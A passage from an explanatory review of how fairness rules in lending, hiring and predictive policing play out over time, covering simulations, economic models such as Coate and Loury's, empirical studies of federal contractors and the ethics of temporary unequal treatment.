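The result above is for Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which minimises the burden on the worst-off group. If the burden is rejection, giving fairness more weight never lowers any group's approval rate. Egalitarian fairness instead minimises the gap between the groups, which the lender can narrow by rejecting good customers from the better-off group. For dominance to hold under egalitarian fairness, the lender must also gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the other, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other after scores change, because the gap could then widen in the opposite direction.

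Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants from the 2003 credit scores that Liu and colleagues had used. In this sample, 88% of people were white and 12% were Black. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. Repayment added 75 points to a score, default removed 150 and rejection removed 50.

Both kinds of fairness lowered the threshold for Black applicants. Under Rawlsian fairness, the threshold for white applicants stayed near 600, and the lender's second-round loss fell as the weight on fairness rose from 0 to about 0.2. Under egalitarian fairness, the threshold for white applicants had reached 700 by the time the weight was about 0.4. The lender's losses on white applicants, who were the majority, outweighed its gains on Black applicants, and its second-round loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

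The researchers then changed the number of points for repayment, using Rawlsian fairness:

| Points for repayment (default removes 150) | Chance of repaying needed for a borrower's score to rise on average | Weights that a fairer policy dominates | Black applicants' threshold at the top of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | Below 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 67% | Below 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 50% | Below 0.27 | 550 |

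When the lender gave fairness no weight, the threshold for Black applicants was a score of about 655. How much lower it should be depends heavily on how much repaying a loan raises a borrower's score. If a lender cut the threshold to 550 because it assumed repayment added 150 points, but repayment added only 37.5, it would probably lend to many people whose scores would fall on average.

A wrong update rule can also reverse the ranking of policies. The example with 400 people gives these second-round profits under four rules:

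| Effect on a person's chance of repaying the next loan | Strict policy | Inclusive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment adds 10 percentage points | 90 | 122 |
| Repayment adds 5 | 63 | 71 |
| Repayment adds nothing | 36 | 20 |
| Repayment adds 10, and so does rejection | 130 | 122 |

If repayment adds 5 points, the inclusive policy does better in the second round but hasn't yet recovered its initial cost of 20. If repayment adds nothing, the lender loses money on the extra borrowers in both rounds. Karlan and Zinman's trial in South Africa found no detectable effect of marginal loans on existing credit scores, so adding nothing may be close to the truth in some markets.

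In the last row, rejected applicants improve as much as borrowers do, perhaps by paying off other debts, and the lender gets better customers without taking any risk. The published model excludes this case because it assumes that rejection never raises a score. It also assumes that a given score always means the same chance of repayment. That assumption appears to fail for high-cost loans in Britain, where Liberman and colleagues found that taking out such a loan lowered people's scores without changing how reliably they repaid their debts.

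### Measures that improve because people are worse off

Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender's results can improve because its decisions have made people less qualified. This can happen if the lender measures its results by accuracy, which counts both wrongful rejections and defaults as errors.

Suppose 100 applicants each have a 40% chance of repaying. A lender that rejects them all makes 40 mistakes, since 40 would have repaid. If it accepts them all, 60 default and their chance of repaying falls to 10%, while the 40 who repay stay at 40%. In the next round, the lender rejects the defaulters and accepts the others, which leads to about 6 wrongful rejections and 24 defaults. That is 30 mistakes, compared with 40 when it rejected everyone, although the average chance of repaying has dropped from 40% to 22% and nobody's chances have improved.

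The researchers found the same effect in the credit-score data when they assumed that scores could only fall, and only after a default. Raising a small weight on fairness made the lender more accurate and lowered the rejection rate of Black applicants, which seemed to help both sides, but Black applicants' average chance of repaying also fell. When the lender counted only its gains and losses on actual loans, raising the weight never improved its results.

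Measures of fairness can mislead in the same way. A measure based on false negatives counts only the rejected people who would have repaid. If a lender rejects 100 people who each have a 40% chance of repaying, it wrongly rejects about 40. If rejection then reduces their chance to 10%, the next audit will find only about 10 wrongful rejections, even though all 100 are still without loans. This effect can close the measured gap between two groups. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that a stricter threshold can't improve the measure if rejection lowers scores by no more than default does, but an auditor would have to know that this condition held.

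Lenders don't observe whether the people they reject would have repaid, so they can't guard against disparity simply by tracking how many people in each group would repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that an equal-opportunity gap computed only from accepted applicants is always zero. Everyone in those data who repaid had received a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups.

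### The price of fairness over one round and many

Jabbari and Wang define the price of fairness as the share of maximum profit that a lender gives up, in the worst case, to keep the gap between two groups' average scores within a chosen limit. It ranges from 0 to 1, and they proved that in a single round it can be close to 1 even if the two groups are almost identical.

Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 members, of whom 980 have a score of 10. In group a, ten of the other 20 score 80 and ten score 20. In group b, the other 20 all score 50. Both groups average 10.8. Suppose also that loans are profitable and raise scores only for people who score 80, all of whom are in group a. Any loan to them raises group a's average, and loans to group b would lower its average. To keep the averages equal, the lender must make no loans and give up all its profit, although 98% of members in both groups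 score 10.

Over many rounds, fairness can cost the lender little or no profit if it treats some unprofitable loans as an investment. The lender approves everyone whose score should rise on average, including people on whom it currently expects a small loss. Their scores gradually rise to the top of the scale. The lender bears the cost early on and then has more reliable customers in both groups. As in the work by Valdrighi and colleagues, the conflict between fairness and profit shrinks because borrowers improve.

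The proofs rely on strong assumptions about that improvement. In the version where scores change after every loan, people worth investing in must almost never default. For example, with a top score of 100, an initial lead of 10 points for group a and a value of 10 for a constant that the proof requires to be large, their default rate could be at most 1%. But a loan to someone with a 99% chance of repaying loses money only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. The theorem therefore has little bearing on people with a 70% chance of repaying, the natural candidates for investment in Liu and colleagues' model.

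Another version lets the lender observe many loans to each person before the score changes. If repayment adds one point and default removes two, the theorem requires about 70 loans per person per round for a simulation of 100 rounds. That many loans might be realistic for small online purchases on credit, but not for mortgages. The theorem also assumes that lending raises the expected score at every level, which removes the danger of lending too much.

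In a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than the three alternatives, including one that maximised each round's profit, even though the data violated one of the assumptions about default. But the scores were synthetic, and their upper limit helped to close the gap by stopping the leading group from rising further. Wealth has no such limit. The main results also assume, as Liu and colleagues do, that a lender never profits from loans that lower scores.

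### Applicants who stop applying

The simulations so far keep everyone in the applicant pool. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, let lending decisions affect who applies. Their simulation begins with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on the Adult income dataset, and the men start out wealthier. A borrower who repays becomes wealthier, while one who defaults keeps the same wealth. Wealthier groups apply more often, and each approval encourages more applications from the same group. The lender is a learning program meant to anticipate how applicants will respond.

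| The lender's aim | Final gap in average wealth | Total profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.5 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 1,087 | 7.4 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal average wealth | 47 | 4.9 |

The lender penalized for unequal true positive rates met its target early. Its penalty then shrank, and the lender behaved much like the one that maximized only profit. Men filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at around 5–7% and later fell to 1.8%. The lender approved creditworthy men and women at similar rates, but fewer and fewer women applied. The wealth penalty, by contrast, continued to affect lending because the wealth gap kept starting to reopen.

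In the Google simulation, the profit-maximising bank left a smaller gap than the equal-opportunity bank. Here, the two were about equally bad, since the difference between 1,181 and 1,087 is well within the variation between runs. Much of this contrast comes from the update rules. Defaults lowered borrowers' scores in the Google simulation, so a bank could harm them by lending too much, whereas defaults did not harm borrowers in this simulation, so the main risk to a group was receiving too few loans.

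The application rule also produces inequality by itself. A simpler learning program ended up approving almost everyone, but a wealth gap of about 3,150 remained because the group that started out wealthier applied more often. With the wealth penalty, the simpler program overcorrected, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's. Palit and colleagues conclude that fairness should be measured by outcomes. Their results support this for the world they built, if the lender can predict how applicants will react.

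Departures can also make a lender look fairer. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, a paper from the University of Southampton, describes a simulation in which people could leave after repeated unjust rejections or after seeing what happened to their peers. When the lender used no fairness criterion, its fairness appeared to improve because disadvantaged applicants had opted out, a form of survivorship bias.

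### Simulating many possible futures

A lender that doesn't know the update rule can simulate many versions of it. The *FairSense* tool does this in three stages:

1. The developers list their design choices and the facts they are unsure of, with several possible values for each.
2. For each combination, the tool simulates the system repeatedly, with random variation, until it has a stable estimate of how much unfairness grows.
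3. A regression then estimates how much of the variation in unfairness each choice or unknown fact explains.

In the lending study, the unknown facts included how many points a borrower gains by repaying (8 to 20) or loses by defaulting (16 to 40). The design choices were whether the bank had to satisfy equal opportunity and how heavily it counted losses from defaults. The researchers ran 6,844 simulations of 768 combinations. They measured unfairness by the largest increase in the gap between the groups' approval rates.

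The kind of bank explained about 76% of the variation, and the profit-maximising bank was fairer in the long run. The weight on defaults, alone and in combination with the kind of bank, explained another 17%. The number of points lost after a default explained only about 1.4% alone and a similar amount in combination with the kind of bank, because it mattered mainly when the bank had to satisfy equal opportunity.

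This suggests that a developer can rank the two banks without knowing exactly how many points a default takes off a borrower's score. But the result depends partly on the ranges the researchers chose, because a factor explains more of the variation when they try a wider range of values for it. The tool also varied the size of the score changes within a single basic model, in which people did not stop applying. Palit and colleagues showed that a different kind of rule can change how the two banks compare.

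The simulations showed a conflict between the bank's profit and the average growth of the gap in credit scores, but no clear conflict between profit and the approval-rate measure. A developer who looked only at approval rates could therefore conclude that fairness would not reduce the bank's profit.

The researchers did not check the simulations against real lending, which they consider very difficult and ethically questionable. They note that their findings agree with those of Liu and colleagues, but this is weak confirmation because the researchers' lending model is based on that work and on the Google simulation. They also suggest that developers monitor the system after deployment and correct the model if people don't respond as expected.

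Testing every combination can take a long time, but a well-chosen sample may be enough. In the lending analysis, a sample of 33 of the 768 combinations covered every pair of values at least once. Testing only that sample took 6 minutes instead of 2.3 hours and ranked the factors in a similar order.

### Choosing a policy for the state it leads to

In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) start with the outcome they want, a fair and stable distribution of scores, and look for a single policy that will bring the population to it if the lender never changes that policy.

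One model treats credit scores as a Markov chain, in which a person's chance of moving to another score depends only on their current score, their group and the lender's policy. Suppose scores are either low or high, and 10% of high scorers in each group move down each round. In group a, 20% of low scorers move up each round, so the share of high scorers settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, where equal numbers move in each direction. In group b, the lender approves fewer low scorers and only 10% move up, so the share settles at 50%. If the lender approves enough low scorers in group b to raise the upward rate to 20%, both groups settle at 67%.

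A group's starting scores don't affect its long-run distribution of scores. A theorem guarantees this for any number of possible scores, as long as people can eventually get from any score to any other and the system doesn't repeat in a fixed cycle. A one-off subsidy that lifts many people to a high score will therefore change the group's distribution only temporarily. A lasting change to the rates at which people move between scores, such as continuing advice to rejected applicants on how to qualify, can change the long-run distribution. In one simulation, such advice raised the long-run approval rate among people who would repay from about 81% to 94%.

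Rateike and colleagues tested the method with four levels of credit score over 200 rounds. The lender aimed to maximise long-run profit while keeping the gap in true positive rates within 0.01. The policy reached this target from every starting distribution they tried. A comparison lender that retrained its model for equal opportunity in every round achieved fairness by lending to everyone. The long-run policy gave up much less profit, but it could exceed the permitted gap for a while before the scores settled.

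Repayment in this simulation probably raises a score, while default leaves it unchanged, which favors borrowers more than the rules used by Google or by Valdrighi and colleagues. The more serious problem is that any error in the estimated rates leads to the wrong long-run distribution of scores. If only 15% of group b's low scorers really move up in the two-score example, its share of high scorers settles at 60%, leaving a permanent gap of 7 percentage points.

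The researchers measured this kind of error with criminal records from the United States. They simulated changes in people's features and then compared a decision-maker that knew the rule with others that had to learn it:

| How the decision-maker learned the rule | Long-run gap in true positive rates (target: 0.01) | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|
| Knew it in advance | 0.009 | 0.0489 |
| Estimated it from past records | 0.070 | 0.0486 |
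| Estimated it, then updated the estimate | 0.010 | 0.0486 |
| Began with an uninformed guess and updated it | 0.080 | 0.0425 |

The decision-maker that relied on past records ended up with a gap seven times the target. Its utility, which corresponds to a lender's profit, was almost the same as with perfect knowledge, so it would have had no financial sign that anything was wrong.

Updating the estimate nearly eliminated the excess gap, but this took ten rounds of new data. Each round could take years, since datasets on reoffending commonly cover two years and loans can run for up to 30 years. At two years per round, the updates would take 20 years, and the method assumes that the rule stays the same throughout.

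## Equal hiring rates and the incentive to gain skills

In the lending models, people's scores changed after a decision. Workers can also respond before a hiring decision, because someone who expects employers to reject them has little reason to pay for training. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed how this response can make a false belief about a group come true. They also showed that requiring equal hiring rates may close the resulting skills gap or widen it.

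### Beliefs that confirm themselves

The model has many employers and two groups of workers, whose training costs have the same distribution:

1. Each worker decides whether to train. Only trained workers are qualified for a better job.
2. An employer sees the worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, but not whether the worker trained.
3. The employer offers the better job if the worker is likely enough to be qualified, given the test result and the employer's belief about the group.
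4. In equilibrium, that belief matches the share of the group who really train.

This example adapts one of Coate and Loury's. Workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the better job is worth 0.9 to a worker. Trained workers pass the test 70% of the time, untrained workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains 1 by giving the better job to a trained worker and loses 3 by giving it to an untrained one, so it needs at least a 75% chance that the worker is trained.

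A pass or a fail settles the matter, so the employer's belief about the group affects only the unclear results. A worker with an unclear result has at least a 75% chance of being qualified if two thirds or more of the group have trained. Two beliefs can then confirm themselves:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' response to an unclear result | Offer the job | Refuse it |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 70% |
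| Chance of the job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Share who train | 72% | 63% |
| Share who get the job | 78% | 44% |

Employers correctly believe that fewer people in group b are qualified, but this is true only because of how employers treat the group. If employers treated applicants from group b as qualified when in doubt, more of the group would train and everyone would gain. No single employer can bring this about, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

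Coate and Loury studied a rule that requires employers to give the better job to the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. The rule uses the same statistic as New York City's audits of hiring tools, the selection rate. They chose it over a requirement to treat equal test results equally because an outsider can enforce it. A regulator rarely sees everything an employer relies on, such as the impression a candidate made in an interview, so equal treatment is harder to check, though it would be easier if the employer relied only on a recorded score.

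### One rule, three outcomes

To comply, employers can hire more people from group b, fewer from group a, or some of each. They choose the cheapest option, which depends on the size of the groups. Starting from the unequal equilibrium, the example leads to these long-run results:

| Rule | Group b's share of workers | Group a: share who train | Group b: share who train |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 72% | 63% |
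| Equal hiring rates | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| Equal hiring rates | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| Equal hiring rates | 3% | 72% | 28% |

When the groups are equally large, employers start offering the job to everyone in group b with an unclear result and, for a while, refuse some people in group a with the same result. Training becomes more worthwhile for group b, and the share who train rises to 72%. Employers would then offer the job to people with unclear results in both groups even without the rule, so the government could withdraw it.

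When group b makes up 70% of workers, accepting everyone in it with unclear results costs employers too much. Employers comply mainly by rejecting workers in group a with unclear results, so fewer people in group a train. The stereotype disappears because group a has fallen to group b's level. Coate and Loury point out that equal beliefs about the two groups are not a gain if the policy lowers employers' opinion of one group and improves nobody's prospects.

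When group b makes up only 3% of the population, employers equalize hiring rates without changing their standard for group a. They promote everyone in group b with an unclear result and about a quarter of those who failed. An employer loses 3 by promoting someone who failed, and only about 0.18 on average by refusing someone in group a with an unclear result. But when group a is more than 17 times as large as group b, employers would have to refuse more than 17 people in group a to avoid promoting one failure in group b, so they lose less by promoting the failures.

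People in group b then have less reason to train, because they might get the job anyway. The share who train falls to 54% in the next round, so employers have to accept more applicants who fail the test to keep the hiring rates equal. The share falls to 44%, then 36%, and settles at 28%, which makes employers' low opinion of the group more accurate than before. By then, 61% of the group b applicants who fail the test get the job. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium.

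An audit of hiring rates would find 78% in both groups. An audit of equal opportunity would find no gap either, because every qualified worker gets the job. The difference is among the unqualified, of whom 20% get the job in group a and 69% in group b. In this model, the value of training is

value of the job × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

which comes to 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72 for group a and 0.9 × (1 − 0.69) = 0.28 for group b. A stricter criterion called equalised odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups, would therefore give the groups equal incentives. But it is harder to audit, since an employer never finds out how many of the people it rejected were qualified.

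Coate and Loury proved that equal hiring rates always end a stereotype if a stricter standard always means fewer people get the job. That requirement can fail because a stricter standard may lead more workers to train, and the extra training can outweigh the extra rejections. As a rule of thumb, the policy is safe if the test is a weak indicator of who trained, or if the average worker would not find training worthwhile even under the standard that most encourages it. The example meets neither condition, because only untrained workers fail the test and well over half of workers train when employers are generous.

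The same problem can arise without any stereotype. Suppose employers judge both groups correctly, but poorer schools make training harder for group b. If standards are already so low that lowering them further discourages training, even a modest requirement to narrow the gap in jobs will widen the gap in skills.

### Paying workers or employers

Coate and Loury found that paying workers is generally a more reliable way to end a stereotype. In the example, suppose the government pays 0.06, about 7% of the job's value, to each member of group b who gets the better job. Even if employers refuse unclear results, training is now worth 0.96 × 0.7 = 0.67, so 67% of the group train. This is just over two thirds, so employers start to accept unclear results and the share who train rises to 77%. When the payments end, that share settles at 72%.

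Paying employers to promote group b can also work in this example, but a large enough payment would lead them to promote people who failed the test. The payment to workers avoids this risk because it makes training more valuable whatever standard employers use.

The exception is a group that employers distrust so much that they give none of its members the job. A bonus for getting the job is then worthless, and nobody in the group trains. Coate and Loury conclude that a rule on hiring rates seems to be the only way to make progress in that case.

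### Equal selection at the start of a career

Equal selection looks better in other models. In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) apply demographic parity only to a worker's first job. Firms must hire the same share of each group into a temporary labour market. Workers later move to a permanent market, where the parity rule no longer applies and firms hire based on past performance.

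In Hu and Chen's model, two groups have the same distribution of ability, but training costs more in the group with the worse reputation, which depends on how many of its members have recently done well at work. The difference in cost represents unequal access to resources. If firms must hire equal shares of both groups, they have to set a lower training requirement for the disadvantaged group. More of its members then get a chance to perform well, the group's reputation improves, and training becomes cheaper for the next generation. Hu and Chen proved that under this rule the groups converge to a single stable equilibrium with equal reputations. The training requirements converge too, so the rule stops affecting firms' decisions and becomes unnecessary.

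Two assumptions prevent a patronising equilibrium. Firms can see how much each worker has trained, so nobody gets a first job without meeting their group's requirement. Workers also need a good record to get later jobs, so they have a reason to make an effort once hired. In Coate and Loury's model, employers see only a noisy test result and make a single decision. An equal hiring rate is therefore less likely to undermine training if it applies to first jobs and workers still have to earn promotion.

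Hu and Chen compared this result with group-blind hiring, which treats equally trained people equally but can let the gap between groups last forever because training costs remain unequal. Some able people in the disadvantaged group are not hired, while less able people in the other group are. The equal-hiring-rate rule leaves nobody worse off than group-blind hiring if firms' demand for skilled workers is unsaturated, meaning that extra skilled workers don't lower wages. Without that condition, the proof doesn't rule out losses for the other group.

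Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, studied a fixed number of places, such as jobs or loans, that go to the people with the highest scores. The scores are perfectly accurate, so every qualified person gets a place and no unqualified person does. Each round, a group's average score changes according to

next average = (1 − α) × current average + β × acceptance rate

where α is the share of the score that people lose each round and β measures how much acceptance helps. In their example, α is 0.5, β is 5, and 50 places are available for 100 people in the protected group and 200 others.

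Suppose the protected group starts with an average score of 1.5 and the others with 1.7. The gap of 0.2 grows to 0.28 after one round and 0.40 after two, because the leading group wins more places, which raises its scores. Eventually the protected group's average falls to zero and the others get every place. Demographic parity gives both groups the same acceptance rate, so the gap halves every round. The groups are equal at the only equilibrium, where choosing the best people within each group gives the same result as choosing the best people overall.

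Parity leaves the other 200 people worse off, although the researchers don't draw attention to this. Without parity, those 200 people average 2.5, for a total of 500. With parity, all 300 people average 1.67, which is also a total of 500. Because the number of places is fixed and each adds the same amount to scores, the rule only moves benefits from one group to the other. Paaßen and colleagues say their model isn't necessarily realistic. People in the model also don't decide whether to train, so a lower standard can't discourage them from training.

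### Whether acceptance raises or lowers later qualification

Acceptance always helps in *Dynamic fairness*, whereas the expectation of easy acceptance can do harm in Coate and Loury's model. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, allow acceptance to help or harm. Accepted people may gain resources and encouragement (the "leg-up" effect) or stop trying (the "lack of motivation" effect).

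A simplified version shows how the same criterion can have opposite results. Suppose a person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends only on their group and the latest decision. Without a fairness criterion, the employer accepts 60% of group a and 40% of group b. With demographic parity, it accepts 50% of each:

| Effect of acceptance | Group | Chance of being qualified if accepted | Chance if rejected | Share qualified without parity | Share qualified with parity |
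|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | a | 70% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| Leg-up | b | 60% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Lack of motivation | a | 50% | 70% | 58% | 60% |
| Lack of motivation | b | 40% | 60% | 52% | 50% |

Parity narrows the gap from 14 percentage points to 10 if acceptance helps, and widens it from 6 to 10 if acceptance harms. In the full model, acceptance rates also respond to changes in qualification, and a person's chance of being qualified depends on whether they were qualified before. Zhang, Tu and colleagues proved that the pattern holds there for both demographic parity and equal opportunity, if scores mean the same in both groups and the system has only one equilibrium.

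If scores mean different things in the two groups, a fairness criterion can create a gap in qualifications. The researchers describe cases where both groups would end up equally qualified without any criterion, but demographic parity or equal opportunity leaves one less qualified than the other. In another case, the groups respond identically to decisions, but unqualified people in group b tend to score lower than unqualified people in group a. If acceptance helps and the benefit of accepting a qualified person is large enough, equal opportunity always narrows the gap, while demographic parity may narrow it or reverse which group is behind.

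In every case analysed, improving people's chances of becoming or staying qualified, whether after acceptance or rejection, raises the group's long-run qualification rate. Mentoring for new employees and advice for rejected applicants are therefore safer than a selection rule whose effect depends on people's motivation.

The researchers tested the criteria on real credit scores but invented people's responses to decisions, which they concede can be "extremely hard to measure". They also treat a person's response to a decision as fixed. In Coate and Loury's model, the harm comes from how employers treat people who haven't trained, so it grows as employers lower the standard. Data on how workers responded to one hiring standard may therefore not predict their response to a lower one.

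### Gaps that survive equal treatment

Equalised odds would give Coate and Loury's two groups the same incentive and therefore the same level of training. This depends on each generation starting afresh. Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, suppose instead that people copy what seems to work for others in their own community. Several isolated communities differ only in size and in how many of their members are qualified at the start, and a bank applies the same credit-score threshold to all of them. In each round,

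next odds of being qualified = current odds × (payoff of qualifying ÷ payoff of not qualifying)

where the odds are the share who are qualified divided by the share who are not. Suppose 60% of one community and 40% of another are qualified, so the odds are 1.5 and 0.67. If qualifying pays 1.2 times as well as not qualifying, the shares rise to 64% and 44%. The payoffs are the same everywhere because the bank treats everyone alike, so the first community's odds are always 2.25 times the second's.

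As more people qualify, the bank lowers its threshold. The system can settle at a point where people gain no more by qualifying than by not qualifying. The share of qualified people in each group then stops changing, so the gap between the groups is permanent even though the bank has satisfied equalised odds in every round.

In Raab and Liu's simulations, demographic parity led to a patronising equilibrium and so didn't solve the problem. They propose measuring the gap each round and adjusting the communities' thresholds slightly in opposite directions until it closes. Near the stable equilibrium, a stricter threshold makes qualifying more worthwhile, so their method raises the threshold for the less qualified community and lowers it for the other. Most people would expect a fairness policy to do the reverse. Raab and Liu note that the bank could also lower both thresholds together, so that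 it rejects nobody whom the common threshold would have accepted.

They describe complete isolation as their weakest assumption. They expect that the gap would eventually close under equal treatment if people also learned from other communities.

Even groups that start out identical can become unequal by chance, as in the college model of Pokharel and colleagues. If the college has room for 30% of the population, its students have a 90% chance of becoming high types, and the leading group has no advantage, a small gap between the groups shrinks by about 14% per generation, so it takes nearly five generations to halve. But if people in the leading group who don't attend college get a boost of at least 15 percentage points in their chance of being high types, the other group ends up with no high types and no college places.

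Chance matters most when places are scarce and groups are small. In simulations with places for a tenth of the population and about ten people per group, the high types at some point came almost entirely from one group. This could happen with promotions at a small firm or selection for a prestigious fellowship, but is much less likely in a national university system. More places reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them. A policy that achieves equality once may therefore need to be applied again.

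### Evidence from federal contractors

A temporary rule is easier to justify if its effects last. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) tested whether they do by studying employers that gained and later lost US government contracts. Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, required contractors above a certain size to compare their employment of minorities with the available qualified workforce, set goals and make a "good faith" effort to meet them. It did not strictly require equal hiring rates. In 2004, officials reviewed only about 1% of the workplaces it covered.

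Miller used employers' annual reports on their workforces from 1978 to 2004. The main sample contained 36,030 workplaces that became contractors during the period and later stopped. Miller tracked the share of employees who were black before and after each change, compared with workplaces in the same region that never had a contract:

| Period | Change in black share of employees |
|---|---|
| Before the first contract | No trend |
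| First five years after becoming a contractor | About +0.8 percentage points |
| Five years after the last contract | About +0.8 points more |

Black workers made up about 13.5% of employees at these workplaces before the first contract, so a gain of 0.8 percentage points is roughly a 6% increase. Their share showed no trend before the contract, which makes it less likely that firms sought contracts because they were already hiring more black workers. The gains were still visible more than ten years after the obligation ended.

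Gains lasted just as well at employers that never won another contract, so Miller found no support for the idea that former contractors kept up their efforts in the hope of one. If firms gave up contracts because compliance had become expensive, that would make lasting gains harder to find. Earlier researchers had mostly found that the policy had little effect from the early 1980s onwards. Miller argues that they underestimated its effect by counting former contractors, which were still changing, as employers outside the policy.

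The study can't show which theory of training is right, because workers decide whether to train based on the whole labour market, which one employer's contract hardly changes. Miller suggests that the rule led employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests, trained personnel staff and links with schools. These remain useful after a contract ends. Coate and Loury's model leaves out this response because its employers can comply only by changing their standards. Miller's evidence is suggestive but doesn't rule out other explanations, such as employers revising their beliefs or black workers preferring workplaces with more black colleagues.

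The economists Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal had earlier studied hiring quotas that courts imposed on police departments in the 1970s. The quotas raised black employment. These gains also persisted after the quotas ended, but they did not keep growing as they did at private contractors.

*Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) conflicts with the earlier contractor findings. It linked federal contracts to census data on employers and their workers from 2000 to 2014. Using a design based on Miller's, it found that gaining a contract had no effect on hiring or on the employment share of any minority group. The two datasets overlap for only five years, so both results could be right if the policy worked in the twentieth century and later stopped working. Still, the newer result is a reason not to assume that the same obligation would produce gains today.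 Neither study measured whether workers gained more skills, the response on which the theories differ.

### Unequal treatment now for equality later

Some of these policies treat groups differently for a time so that the groups can be equal later. Raab and Liu describe a tension between the means and the ends of fairness, because the bank in their model has to violate equalised odds while closing the gap between groups. In Hu and Chen's model, firms likewise need to set different training requirements for each group until the groups' reputations converge.

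Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, argue that we should morally evaluate a policy's whole trajectory, not only how closely it approaches an ideally fair end state. That includes its timing and its robustness. Two policies that end in equality can differ greatly in both. Parity halves the gap every round in the model by Paaßen and colleagues, while merit-based admission can take almost five generations to halve it in the college model. A rule is also a poor choice for a government that doesn't know how employers will comply if it raises group b to group a's level when the groups are equally large but leads to a patronising equilibrium when group b makes up 3% of workers.

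Judging a system by its whole trajectory means that equal treatment in every round isn't enough to make it fair, and that a good end state doesn't excuse whatever happens on the way. This standard therefore doesn't automatically favour temporary unequal treatment.

Opponents of unequal treatment can argue that an uncertain benefit to a group does not justify a certain wrong to an identifiable person. When employers comply with equal hiring rates in the example with equally large groups, they reject some members of group a whose unclear results would otherwise have got them the job. Those workers did not create the stereotype, and most of them are qualified. The benefit goes to other people, many of them in a later generation, and doesn't compensate the workers who were rejected. If everyone has a right to be judged by the same standard, a forecast of future equality is not enough to suspend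 that right. The forecasts are also weak, since small changes in the assumptions reverse them.

This objection also applies when the people harmed are disadvantaged. Without a general lowering of thresholds, Raab and Liu's remedy would reject some members of the less qualified community whom a common standard would have accepted. They would lose out so that their community could become more qualified in future.

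Defenders of temporary measures can reply that a common standard also harms people. In Hu and Chen's model, group-blind hiring shuts out able people in the disadvantaged group because training costs them more, through no fault of their own. Many of them never applied or trained, so they are harder to identify than someone an employer turned away under a quota, but their loss is just as real. An employer who keeps the common standard is therefore also choosing who is harmed. People still disagree about whether deliberately applying a different standard to someone is worse than leaving in place a disadvantage that other people created.

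The answer matters less if a policy can avoid disadvantaging individual applicants. Coate and Loury's payments to workers still favour one group, but taxpayers fund them and nobody has to lose a job. Better screening, which Miller suspects is how contractors responded, costs the employer money and can help qualified applicants from any group. The case for unequal selection is stronger when such alternatives can't work, for example when members of a group never get the job and so have no reason to train.

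A temporary policy also needs a safe way to end. In the patronising equilibrium, employers bear most of the loss while the rule lasts. For every 100 workers in group b, employers go from gaining 44 to losing 121, while the workers get the better job as often as group a. If the government then withdrew the rule, employers would go back to hiring only those who passed the test. At first, only 20% of group b would get the better job, less than half the share before the rule, because so many of them had reasonably decided that training wasn't worth it.

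## Predictive policing and the records it creates

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to forecast where crime will happen, and police send patrols to the places with the highest forecasts. Decisions in the lending and hiring models changed people, but patrols can change crime statistics even if nobody behaves differently, because officers mostly record offences where they patrol. A force can keep patrols in proportion to recorded crime in every district while the records drift away from the true crime rates.

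### An urn with two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of balls. Each ball is a recorded incident, and its colour stands for one of two districts. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send their one officer to the matching district. If the officer finds an incident, they add another ball of that colour. The model uses the generous assumption that an officer finds incidents at the district's true crime rate. The goal is for a district with 60% of the crime to get 60% of the patrols.

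Suppose a patrol finds an incident 10% of the time in district a and 11% of the time in district b, so that b has 52% of the crime. To show the average path, the table below has 1,000 patrols per round. The police split them equally at first, then in proportion to the incidents found in the previous round:

| Round | Patrols in a | Patrols in b | Incidents found in a | Incidents found in b | b's share of incidents |
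|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 | 52% |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 | 55% |
| 5 | 406 | 594 | 41 | 65 | 62% |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 | 72% |
| 20 | 141 | 859 | 14 | 95 | 87% |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 | 99% |

After the first round, the records are exactly right. Each later round counts the difference in crime again, because b has more incidents per patrol and also gets more patrols. Each round multiplies the ratio of b's recorded incidents to a's by 1.1.

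Ensign and colleagues proved that if only patrols add to the records, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference. If the crime rates are equal, the records settle at a random split whose odds depend on the starting counts. If each district starts with one recorded incident, every split is equally likely. If they start with 80 and 20, the split averages 80:20, although crime is the same in both districts.

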